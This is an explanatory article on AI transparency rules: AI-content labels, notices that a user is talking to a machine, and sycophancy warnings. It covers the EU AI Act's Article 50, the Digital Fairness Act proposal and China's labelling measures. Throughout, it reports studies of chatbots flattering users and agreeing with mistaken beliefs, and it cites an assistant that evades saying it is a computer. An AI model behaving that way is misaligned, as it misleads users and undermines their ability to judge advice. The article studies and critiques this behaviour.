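# Transparency requirements for AI systems: notices that content is AI-generated, that a user is talking to a machine, or that a system is sycophantic

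## Three kinds of notice and what each is meant to do

Transparency requirements for AI systems require companies that make or use generative AI to tell people certain facts about it. Governments have adopted or are considering three kinds: notices that a machine made a piece of content, notices that a user is talking to a machine, and warnings that a chatbot tends to agree with its users. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers the first two but not the third. The three depend on different kinds of knowledge and fail at different points, though people often call them all "transparency".

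A content label is a visible or audible statement that AI generated or altered an image, video, recording or text. An example is the line "AI-generated" under a social media video of a flooded high street that a model produced from a typed description. An interaction notice tells people that they are dealing with an AI system and not a human being, as when a synthetic voice answers a call to an electricity company and says so at the start. A sycophancy notice warns that the system may agree with or validate its user even when the user is wrong. It could be a banner above a chat in which someone describes an argument with their sister and the chatbot replies that they were right to be angry and that she owes them an apology. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with such banners, in which people talked through a real conflict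 of their own.

Somebody was present when the flood video was made and knows whether it came from a model. Even in grey areas, such as a real photograph with a retouched sky or a human agent reading out a machine's draft, somebody knows what the machine did. Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user when this is not warranted. It is much harder to identify because someone has to judge whether the agreement was warranted. A chatbot that confirms a correct answer is just being accurate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. Whether the reply about the sister was sycophantic depends partly on who was in the right, and the chatbot had only one side of the story.

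In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) distinguish informational sycophancy (confirming that Sydney is the capital of Australia) from cognitive sycophancy (agreeing that one failed exam has ruined a future) and affective sycophancy (encouraging a user's anger at a colleague). They expect more harm when flattery uses personal details, and less when the system also asks the user to explain or reconsider. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Because sycophancy varies in form and with context, a fixed banner can be accurate about a system in general and still give the user no information about the reply on the screen.

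*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) distinguishes labels that describe how content was produced from labels that warn it may mislead. An AI-content label describes production, so it can appear on an accurate documentary clip and be absent from a false clip made by a person. A sycophancy notice warns of possible harm.

### How approval training produces sycophancy

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and after that usually on human approval (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In this last stage, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The procedure does not distinguish answers that raters chose because they were true from answers they chose because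 they were pleasant to read. If raters lean toward answers that side with the user, the reward model can learn to score those answers higher.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a chatbot more sycophantic than it was before. In their idealised version, training reweights the answers the model would already have given:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

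Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before the training, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the training favors high-reward answers. Agreement with a false belief rises exactly when the agreeing answers have a larger average value of $e^{\beta r}$ than the correcting ones. Suppose, for example, that every agreeing answer scores one unit above every correcting answer, and $\beta$ is 1. Then the odds of agreement go up by a factor of about 2.7. The probability of agreement rises most on questions where the model already gave both kinds of answer fairly often. A model that agreed with mistaken users half the time now does so 73% of the time, while one that did so 1% of the time now does so just under 3% of the time.

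Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They planted a user's mistake in factual questions, sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with the models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the best-scoring answer from larger batches made the output more sycophantic. On the others it made the output more truthful, so by this measure approval training pushed toward correction more often than toward flattery.

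The human preference for agreement that is thought to drive sycophancy looks weaker than is usually suggested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three datasets. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the last, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. It also depended on who was judging and what instructions they had. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points among visitors to an open model-comparison site and slightly negative in a dataset that sampled annotators across five countries.

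Other researchers doubt that approval training is the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a serious caveat, which is that larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the example data, so human approval may have had an indirect effect. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) partly reconciles the two views. It found that models defer to a claim in the prompt straight out of pretraining, whereas the tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects mostly appears in later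 training. Approval training probably amplifies a habit that has several sources, so fixing only the ratings would not remove it.

### What a notice has to achieve

All three notices are meant to protect user agency, a person's ability to understand what is influencing them and to choose and act accordingly. That definition is too vague to test. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, uses a more precise one. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In the quarrel, the user might come to believe that the sister started it when she did not, adopt the chatbot's verdict that the slight was unforgivable when they would normally forgive it, or send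 a message the chatbot drafted and regret it. Some users in the study had done something like this and later wrote "it wasn't me".

They estimate that the severe forms occur in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than the baseline, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of agency. Letting the user make the final decision is not enough either. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that people who choose whether to use AI-written material do not necessarily control what it does.

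A usable test of a notice compares people who saw it with people who did not. It checks whether those who saw the notice are more likely to know what they are dealing with, and whether they rely less on bad advice while still using good advice. A notice that lowers trust in everything equally makes people warier without helping them tell good advice from bad.

Getting that far takes a chain of steps:

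1. Someone knows the fact.
2. Someone attaches the notice.
3. The notice survives copying, cropping and reposting.
4. A platform, app or phone line presents it.
5. The person notices it.
6. The person understands it.
7. It changes what the person can do.

The later steps come from decades of research on safety warnings. Wogalter and colleagues' (2002) model runs from source and channel through attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation to behaviour. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* notes that any stage can be a bottleneck. Losses also compound, so if each of the seven steps independently succeeded nine times in ten, the whole chain would succeed less than half the time.

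Each notice can fail at a different point. Whoever generated the flood video knows where it came from, but the label may be gone by the third repost. The electricity company knows that a machine is answering and controls the line, so an interaction notice depends only on the company's willingness to give one. A fraudster using the same software has a strong reason not to. A sycophancy notice doesn't have to survive copying, because the provider, the company that develops or markets the system, also controls the chat window. But although the provider may know how often the model flatters people on a benchmark, it does not know whether the model is flattering a particular user at a given moment.

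People can easily fail to understand a warning they see every day. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) notes that users get used to repeated disclaimers and stop reading them, and that they may take a line such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign that the system is honest.

A *minimal* notice is the least information that completes the chain without restricting what the system may do. The shortest wording often falls below that minimum, because a two-word label doesn't help if nobody understands it. Adding detail has drawbacks too. *Unspectacular Feed* cites research in which detailed disclosures about AI use in news led readers to check sources more but reduced their reported trust and subscriptions, even though participants had said they preferred the detail. Even when people understand a notice, they can't always take the last step and act on it. Someone who dislikes the flood video can scroll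 past it, but a caller with a billing dispute may have no other number to call. Giving that caller a human to talk to would complete the chain, but requiring this would impose a duty to provide a service, not just information.

### Red flags and counterfeit people

In *Turing's Red Flag*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) proposed a general duty of this sort well before chatbots became convincing. He named his "Turing Red Flag law" after Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. Walsh's law would require designers to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and would require the system to "identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent". Only the second requirement is a notice. The first limits what people may build, and Walsh conceded that it would have drawbacks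 for interactive fiction and perhaps for robot companions for the elderly.

Walsh applied the idea to driverless cars, online poker, machine-written news and Apple's assistant Siri, which, when asked whether it was a computer, replied, "I can neither confirm nor deny my current existential status." He ended with the example of a phone call that opens by disclosing that an AI bot is speaking and lets callers press 1 for a real person. Walsh acknowledged that the 1865 act restricted vehicles more than safety required and that the railways profited from it. He still defended the idea behind it, that the public had a right to be forewarned while society adjusted, and thought that society might repeal a Turing law once AI systems became the norm.

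By 2019, official guidance from the European Union's expert group on AI said that AI systems must not represent themselves as human and that users have a right to be informed, according to tcworld's *Documenting trustworthy AI*.

In a May 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called for a ban on creating "counterfeit people", digital people who can pass for real, and on "passing along" such counterfeits. He argued that democracy needs the informed consent of the governed, and that whoever controls convincing fake people can capture attention and steer opinion. Even if people learned to expose the fakes, he thought, they would damage trust enormously. He modeled his remedy on the EURion constellation, a pattern printed on banknotes to protect against counterfeiting. AI output would carry a comparable watermark (a signal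 in the content that software can read), and software on phones, computers and televisions would interrupt the marked fakes with a warning. He wanted "horrific penalties" for disabling the marks, and liability for misuse.

The banknote comparison is useful because it deals with the copying and presentation steps, which Walsh did not address. But the plan also looks weakest here, because central banks issue all genuine notes, whereas a great many companies and hobbyists can generate a video, and Dennett's scheme needs nearly all of them, as well as every device maker, to cooperate. Marcus (2026), in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, renewed the call three years later, citing an AI agent that can telephone people while posing as human. He would also stop chatbots from using the first person, which restricts their design and goes well beyond a minimal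 notice.

### The right to know, and who does the work

A notice that completes every other step but changes nobody's behavior may still be owed. People have an interest in not being deceived about what they are talking to, whatever they then decide. Walsh draws a parallel with laws in many places that require companies to inform callers before recording them. It would be odd to scrap those laws because hardly anyone hangs up. Even when the average effect is zero, the fact may matter a great deal to a few people. Notifying people also respects them in a way that covert steering does not. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) argues that labels appeal openly to a person's capacity to deliberate by giving them information to weigh.

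The right-to-know argument is strongest for notices about identity and origin, which disclose a plain fact. It can also cover tendencies such as sycophancy, just as patients have a claim to know a drug's side effects, but only once someone has measured the tendency well enough to describe it. If lawmakers justify a sycophancy banner by saying it will stop people from acting on flattery, evidence that people do so anyway counts against the banner, even if people have a right to know. The argument is also weaker where people already know what the notice discloses. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) observes that an AI label tells most chatbot users little that is new.

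Consumer advocates worry most that a notice can move responsibility from the maker to the user. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, makes this argument about addictive design, not AI notices. In its proposed Digital Fairness Act, the European Commission recognises that autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, but largely requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but decided against it, partly out of concern for business models. Domínguez de Olazábal expects a repeat of cookie banners, with users clicking through controls while the addictive design continues.

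The objection is weak against a label on the flood video, because being synthetic is not a defect the maker should have repaired. It is much stronger against sycophancy notices, because the provider chose the training data and can change the model. Yang and colleagues add that tracing sycophancy to human preferences tends to blame users, although developers are the ones who gain from the extra engagement. A warning banner would then make users responsible for dealing with the problem as well as for causing it. A notice could still accompany duties on the provider, and the banner would at least be evidence that the maker knew its system flatters people. Lawmakers could also state that giving the notice is no defence for the conduct it describes, which is close to what Domínguez de Olazábal wants clarified about off switches.

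## The European Union's Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency rules to protect people who encounter AI systems or their output. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first two paragraphs apply to providers, including companies that build a chatbot for their own use and run it under their own name. The next two apply to deployers, and the fifth sets the timing and form of every notice. A company that builds a video generator and uses it to make its own advertisements is both provider and deployer, and has both sets of duties.

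Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they show how regulators are likely to read it. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), it settled the text on 20 July, only 13 days before the duties began, and put off formal adoption until every translation was ready.

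### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Under paragraph 1, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed they are dealing with an AI system. The European Commission counts any two-way exchange of information or actions as interaction, whether typed, spoken or physical, so the duty applies to voice assistants, companion chatbots, robot pets and bots on social networks. It does not apply to spam filters or recommender systems, because people do not interact with them directly.

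A notice that the user is talking to a machine may not be required when a human reviews and passes on the machine's output. For example, if a customer service agent checks a machine's draft and sends it, the customer is dealing with the agent, so no notice is needed. But the possibility that a human could step in is not enough, so a company can't avoid the notice by having one employee nominally supervise thousands of chats.

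Providers must give the notice no later than the start of the first interaction. They can choose its wording and format. A line such as "You are interacting with an AI system" beside the chat box is enough, and so is a spoken sentence at the start of a call. But the Commission rejects several methods when a provider uses them alone: a clause in the terms and conditions, a general statement that a website uses AI, a watermark that only software can read, the bare word "assistant", or a distinctive tone on a phone line. It also rejects "This system uses LLMs", because this names a technology and leaves users to work out that they aren't talking to a human.

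One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as companion chatbots, financial and health advice, and conversations with children or people in distress. A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks or seems confused about it. This rule probably does more for user agency than a permanent banner, because people get the information when they can use it.

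Paragraph 1 has two exceptions. First, authorities may run undercover AI systems without a notice if a law authorises this for fighting crime, though a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still carry one. The second exception, which is the one that matters to ordinary companies, covers interactions that are obviously with a machine.

### What counts as obvious

The test under the Act is whether it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are interacting with an AI system. This person is the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. Under the European Commission's approach, the provider first identifies the system's likely users, including foreseeable users it did not target, and then judges what an average member of that group would realise in the circumstances. A human-sounding voice or a profile picture of a person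 makes it less obvious that the system is a machine, while visible mechanical parts make it more obvious.

The Commission wants providers to use the exception only where there is "almost no doubt left". It accepts a code-review chatbot open only to professional developers, an office assistant for trained staff, and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. It does not accept a help-desk chatbot or a robot pet that closely resembles a real animal. People may know that chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one. Providers cannot rely on the exception if the general public can access the system, including children or elderly people for whom its nature is less obvious.

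On this reading, nearly every public chatbot needs a notice, even those whose users deliberately opened an AI app and learn little from being told. The narrow reading still seems right, because a redundant line is a small burden and the alternative would let each provider decide how perceptive its own customers are. However, it does add to the notices that people learn to skip.

### Agents that contact other people

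An AI agent takes actions for someone, such as booking a table, haggling over a price or answering mail, so it contacts people who never chose to use AI. Conventus Law points out in a commentary on the draft guidelines that the AI Act never uses the word "agent". The Commission considered amending the Act to add agents but decided to deal with them in the guidelines instead.

The European Commission reads paragraph 1 as protecting both the person who instructs an agent and anyone the agent contacts. An agent that phones a restaurant must disclose that it is an AI system and whom it is acting for. An agent that writes an email can put the notice in a label at the top. Providers often can't know in advance whether an agent will encounter a person. In that case, they must build and instruct it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. Conventus Law describes this as a shift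 from requiring disclosure only when interaction is certain to requiring it when interaction is plausible. An agent must also identify itself to its own user at each new interaction and at key steps, such as asking for authorisation or reporting back. Exchanges between machines need no notice if the results are not meant to reach a person.

Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, likewise tells providers that agents able to interact with people fall under paragraph 1, which follows easily from the text. The duty to name the person behind the agent has less support in the text, because paragraph 1 requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission derives that duty from the need to know who delegated the task and who is responsible for it, and a court could find that the Commission had gone further than the Act allows.

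A restaurant owner who hears "I am an AI system" but no name can't judge whether to hold the table, and won't know whom to call if nobody turns up. However, a spoken name is easy to fake. The Commission mentions that the EU's Digital Identity Wallets could store electronic proof of an agent's identity and authority, but it expects verifiable identification only as far as feasible.

### Marks that software can read

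Under paragraph 2, providers of systems that generate or alter audio, images, video or text must both put a machine-readable mark in the output and provide a way to detect it. Together, the marking and detection must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as this is technically feasible. The European Commission explains that a reliable method identifies a provider's output under normal conditions, and a robust one still does so after common alterations and deliberate attacks. Interoperability means that detection works across different companies' systems. Providers may use one technique or combine several, such as a watermark and metadata attached to the file. They don't have to use techniques that don't exist yet.

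Paragraph 5 requires information to reach people by their first exposure to the content. For marks, the Commission takes "first exposure" to mean the moment when someone decides to check a file with a detection tool. A person who scrolls past a synthetic video of a flooded street without suspecting it therefore learns nothing from the mark that paragraph 2 requires.

Providers need not mark the results of standard editing, or changes that do not substantially alter the user's material. Brightening the sky in a photograph needs no mark, but inserting storm clouds would require one if they changed what the picture meant. Correcting an article's grammar or translating it needs no mark, but summarising it does. Some of these distinctions are debatable. For example, the Commission treats colourising a black-and-white picture as a standard edit, although the software has to guess the colours.

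It also leaves out computer code, very short outputs such as single words, and messages that pass only between machines. Technical documents that stay inside a company can be exempt under strict conditions. A live video-game or virtual-reality scene can also be exempt if nobody records it, marking is not feasible, and the players know that AI made it.

### Labels that people can see

Paragraph 3 covers systems that use biometric data to infer people's emotions or sort people into categories. Deployers must inform the people exposed to these systems. The European Commission gives the example of an exhibition where cameras assign visitors to age groups and a sign at each entrance must tell them so.

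Paragraph 4 requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" broadly enough to include a street that could plausibly exist. Content showing a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, or mice debating cheese in an advertisement, is not a deepfake. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer did not mean to deceive anyone.

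The Commission also sets a lower threshold for deepfakes than for chatbots. The test in paragraph 1 is what an average member of the audience would realise, whereas content can count as a deepfake if it would mislead only part of the foreseeable audience, such as children. The label must be visible or audible without any special tool, so a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. It must appear by the time each person first encounters the content. If viewers may join a video partway through, a label at the beginning is not enough, and the deployer should repeat it later if possible.

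Evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works are still covered, but by a lighter rule. The makers of a film with a digitally de-aged actor must disclose the de-ageing, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the film. If the audience might be unsure what kind of work it is watching, the ordinary rule applies. Deadpan satire therefore has trouble qualifying for the lighter rule, because it relies on the audience not recognising it immediately. The ordinary rule also applies to a work that is both creative and informative.

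Paragraph 4 also covers text, but only text that someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission's examples include a weather institute's storm warning and a summary of an article about a town council's decision. Paragraph 4 does not cover fantasy novels or a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user.

Publishers can leave the label off such text if a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The review must address the substance and include at least fact-checking, so running a spell-checker or glancing over the page doesn't qualify. The exception no longer applies if AI substantively rewrites the text after the editor has signed off. The publisher should also make the identity and contact details of the responsible person or body easy to find.

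Under this exception, readers of a checked article don't learn that a machine wrote it, but they know who is responsible for mistakes. That is a reasonable exchange if the aim is to prevent the spread of falsehoods, but it is harder to reconcile with a right to know. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether an editor checked the facts or only skimmed the text. If responsible publishers mostly rely on the exception, though, the label will appear mainly on text that nobody has checked, which would give readers good reason to take it seriously.

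### Private users and platforms

The duties in paragraph 4 do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission gives the example of individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. Much of the content that viewers would most like to see labelled presumably comes from such people. The provider of the tool must still mark the file, but the Act does not require the person posting it to add a visible label.

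A service that only distributes what others have made is not a deployer, so paragraph 4's disclosure duty does not apply to it. The Commission "strongly" encourages such services to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but does not require this. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills the gap by requiring the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks. The act lists prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video as one possible measure, but these services may choose others.

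Article 50 is strong on the first steps of a notice, where the maker knows that content is AI-generated and marks it. It is much weaker on whether the mark survives reposting and whether anyone shows it to the viewer. Providers must make marks that resist alteration, but Article 50 does not require intermediaries between the provider and the viewer to preserve those marks or show what they contain.

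### The Code of Practice and the EU icon

A voluntary code, published on 10 June 2026, offers companies a standard way to comply with paragraphs 2 and 4, but does not cover the interaction notice in paragraph 1. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts wrote it. The process began in September 2025 and included three rounds of consultation and more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and member states.

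The first section asks providers to commit to marking and detection methods for audio, images, video and text. The second asks deployers to commit to labelling deepfakes and public-interest text, and gives practical advice on designing and placing labels, including for artistic works and for text under editorial control. An annex supplies an EU icon in three variants, which deployers may use instead of designing their own label. Making the icon optional weakens it somewhat, because people learn a symbol by seeing it often, and a viewer who knows the EU icon may not recognise a broadcaster's own label.

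The code adds no duties to those in the Act, and the Commission says the code separates the measures the law requires from optional ones. If the code is judged adequate, regulators will focus on whether signatories keep its commitments, and may treat those commitments as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. Companies can opt out of individual sections, but they lose the benefits of signing for those sections.

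Companies that do not sign the code must show that their own methods meet the legal standard. The European Commission suggests that they compare those methods with the code's measures point by point, and warns that regulators may send them more requests for information. If the Commission had found the code inadequate, it could have written common rules that bind everyone.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

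Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty in paragraph 2. The delay did not cover the interaction notice, so a chatbot launched in 2024 that also generates images had to identify itself as AI from August but could leave its images unmarked until December.

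Nobody has to go back and label old deepfakes. For text, however, the requirement depends on the date of publication, so an article that a machine wrote in July 2026 needs a label if a site publishes it in September without human review.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000. EU institutions that break the rules face fines of up to €750,000.

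National market surveillance authorities do most of the supervising. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with paragraphs 1 and 2 where a company has built a system on its own general-purpose model, as is the case for many of the best-known chatbots. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. Authorities could not enforce the marking duty against established products until 2 December 2026.

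### One video, from chatbot to news site

Suppose a software company offers the public a chatbot that can also generate video. An editor at a news site asks it for a realistic clip of a flooded high street, and the site publishes the clip with a report on a recent storm.

As the provider, the software company must tell the editor when she opens the chat that she is dealing with an AI system. She probably knows, but the exception for obvious cases doesn't apply because the chatbot is open to everyone. The company must also put a machine-readable mark in the clip, covering both picture and sound, and give the public a way to detect the mark.

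The news site is the deployer rather than the editor, because she works under its authority. The clip shows a street that could exist and a flood that could have happened, and readers expect a news site's pictures to be real, so it is a deepfake even if the editor only wanted an illustration. The site must label it visibly. Her careful review doesn't exempt the clip, because the editorial exception covers text, not video. She can't call the clip creative either, because its informative purpose prevails.

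If the chatbot also wrote the report, the site may publish the report without a label, provided someone checked the facts and the site takes editorial responsibility. Readers could then see a labelled video above an unlabelled article that the same chatbot produced in the same conversation. If the editor has an agent write to shopkeepers on the street for comments, the agent must tell them that it is an AI system acting for the news site.

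Then a reader downloads the clip, crops out the label and posts it for friends. Paragraph 4 does not require him to disclose anything, because he is acting privately, and it does not cover the social network, because the network is not a deployer. The hidden mark may still be in the file, but his friends will learn about it only if the network chooses to read and display it, or if one of them gets suspicious and checks.

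If a member of the public had made the clip at home and the news site had only republished it, the site would not have used the AI system under its own authority. Article 50 would then not require the site to label the clip, though media law or professional rules might. The same clip could appear on the same page with nobody under an Article 50 duty to label it visibly. The duty depends on who used the AI system, even though viewers need the same information in either case.

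### Sycophancy and the Digital Fairness Act

Article 50 has no rule on sycophancy, and the guidelines never mention it. The closest they come is in explaining the purposes of paragraph 1, where the European Commission, citing the Act's preamble, says the interaction notice should help people avoid overreliance and adjust their trust in what a system produces. The Commission wants reminders for companion chatbots because users may grow attached to them, and in settings such as health advice because users there are more likely to be misled. But the reminder only repeats that the user is talking to a machine. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to be angry with their sister won't learn from it that the chatbot tends to take their side.

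A sycophancy notice would not have been a strange addition to Article 50. The sign that paragraph 3 requires at the exhibition entrance describes what a system is doing to visitors, which makes it closer to a sycophancy notice than a video label is. But the exhibition's operator knows whether the cameras are sorting visitors by age, while a provider does not know whether a particular answer is flattery.

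General consumer law might also require companies to disclose sycophancy. It already forbids traders from misleading consumers, by statement or omission, about a product's main characteristics, and a marked tendency to flatter is arguably one of them. The Commission uses the rule only to say that traders may have to tell customers that an AI coach is an AI before selling them a subscription.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the existing directive on unfair commercial practices with a single regulation. The regulation would apply directly, whereas each of the 27 member states has had to write the directive into its own law. In its explanation of the proposal, the Commission lists new rules on manipulative interface design, influencer marketing, unfair personalisation, practices that push consumers to spend more, addictive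 design, pricing and contracts, but not on sycophancy.

Two of these rules could still reach chatbots. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing or running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. This might well cover a shopping chatbot that tries to sell more by praising every choice a customer makes. A chatbot that wrongly tells someone they were right about their sister is a much harder case, because the proposal concerns commercial practices and no purchase is at stake. The rules on addictive design also touch on some AI interactions but, as Domínguez de Olazábal objected, they mostly give users an off switch. Both sets of rules regulate how a product behaves, and neither would require a notice that it tends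 to agree with its users.

The proposal is more definite about agents. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, describes rules in Articles 26 and 27 for automated systems that conclude contracts for consumers. The definition covers software that can decide and act with legal effect without human intervention. It does not depend on the AI Act's definition of AI, so the law firm Bristows thinks simple rule-based shopping tools could also be covered. The rules apply even if the user approves every purchase.

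On first use, the consumer would have to choose actively among three levels of autonomy:

- confirming every contract the agent proposes;
- confirming only some, according to criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price;
- confirming none, so that the agent buys on its own.

The trader offering the agent would have to record the choice in a durable form and let the consumer change it at any time. Before each request for consent, the agent would have to give the price, the seller's identity and other basic information. The lawyer Christoph Busch, whose work on agents the Commission's impact assessment cites, says the duty to inform should keep agents from becoming "double agents".

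The proposed rules protect the person who sends an agent, and so complement the guidelines on Article 50, which mainly protect the person the agent contacts. They also give the sender more ways to act than a notice does. For example, a shopper who learns that an agent can buy without asking can set a price limit on the same screen. Although the third option would still be the user's own choice, it could undermine this protection if most people choose it to save time.

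The proposal also has stronger penalties than Article 50. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the final text enters into force.

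## China's labelling and companion chatbot rules

Four Chinese government agencies issued labelling measures for AI-generated content in March 2025. Since 1 September 2025, the measures have applied to the app that makes a clip, the person who uploads it and the platform that shows it. Article 50, by contrast, imposes no duty on a private person who crops the label off a synthetic video and reposts it, or on the social network that shows the copy. A second set of Chinese rules, in force since 15 July 2026, covers companion chatbots and includes a restriction on excessive flattery, which Article 50 lacks.

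### Visible labels and hidden metadata

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025) contains the labelling measures and the regulator's explanation of them. A company whose generator could confuse or mislead the public must add a label that people can see or hear. A video needs one label on its opening frame and another around the player. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm, though listeners probably wouldn't know what the rhythm means. If users can download or export the content, the file must contain the label too.

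The company must also record in the file's metadata that the content is AI-generated, along with the company's name or code and a number for the item. This metadata is stored in the file's header, so a screen recording does not copy it. Watermarks are optional. The regulator said that watermarks in media files, like hidden marks in text, were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. The EU's rules are stricter on this point and require marks to withstand common alterations as far as technically feasible.

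A company may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The company must keep, for at least six months, a log of who received the copy. Anyone who then publishes the content must declare that it is AI-generated and label it. The measures also forbid anyone, including private individuals, from maliciously removing, altering, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools for doing so.

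### One video through the system

Suppose a woman in Chengdu asks a Chinese video app for a realistic clip of a flooded high street. The app labels the clip, writes the metadata and gives her a file that contains both. When she uploads it to Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, she must declare that AI made it, and Douyin must give her a tool for doing so. Douyin must also check the metadata itself. The notice it puts beside the clip depends on what it finds:

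| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata stating that the file is AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares it | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

When uploaders say their content is AI-generated, the platform labels it only as something that "may be" AI-generated, which is odd because uploaders usually know better than anyone. In all three cases the platform must also add the AI marking to the file's metadata, with the platform's name or code and a content number, so a file wrongly suspected of being AI-generated can keep that marking when it is shared.

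Her neighbour then records the clip off his screen, crops out the label and posts the copy on the social network Weibo as news. He has broken the rules by failing to declare that the clip is AI-generated, and probably also by removing the label. The copy lacks the original metadata, so Weibo will label it only if its software finds traces of AI in the picture. The measures set no minimum accuracy for that search. If the software misses the traces, viewers will see no label, as might also happen in Europe.

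### Enforcement since September 2025

Large platforms, including WeChat, Douyin, Weibo and Xiaohongshu, began displaying labels when the measures took effect, according to Tech Edition's *China enforces mandatory AI content labels on major social media platforms*. WeChat also warned users not to remove or hide the labels. But ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* reports "an abundance of AI-generated videos with no labels at all" on Chinese social media after that date.

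The first major enforcement action the authorities disclosed came in February 2026, according to Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026). In that action, 13,421 accounts were penalised and more than 543,000 items were removed, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). In March, regulators told 12 major platforms to test and improve their labelling tools (Yicai Global, 2026).

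In April the authorities turned to the companies, penalising them for failing to label AI-generated content. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) names CapCut, Dreamina AI and the companion app Maoxiang. The measures available to local regulators included interviews, formal warnings and orders to correct the failure. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) adds that the individuals responsible were penalised.

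By September, a wider campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). It also targeted false information, vulgar content and impersonation, so the total doesn't show how many items lacked labels.

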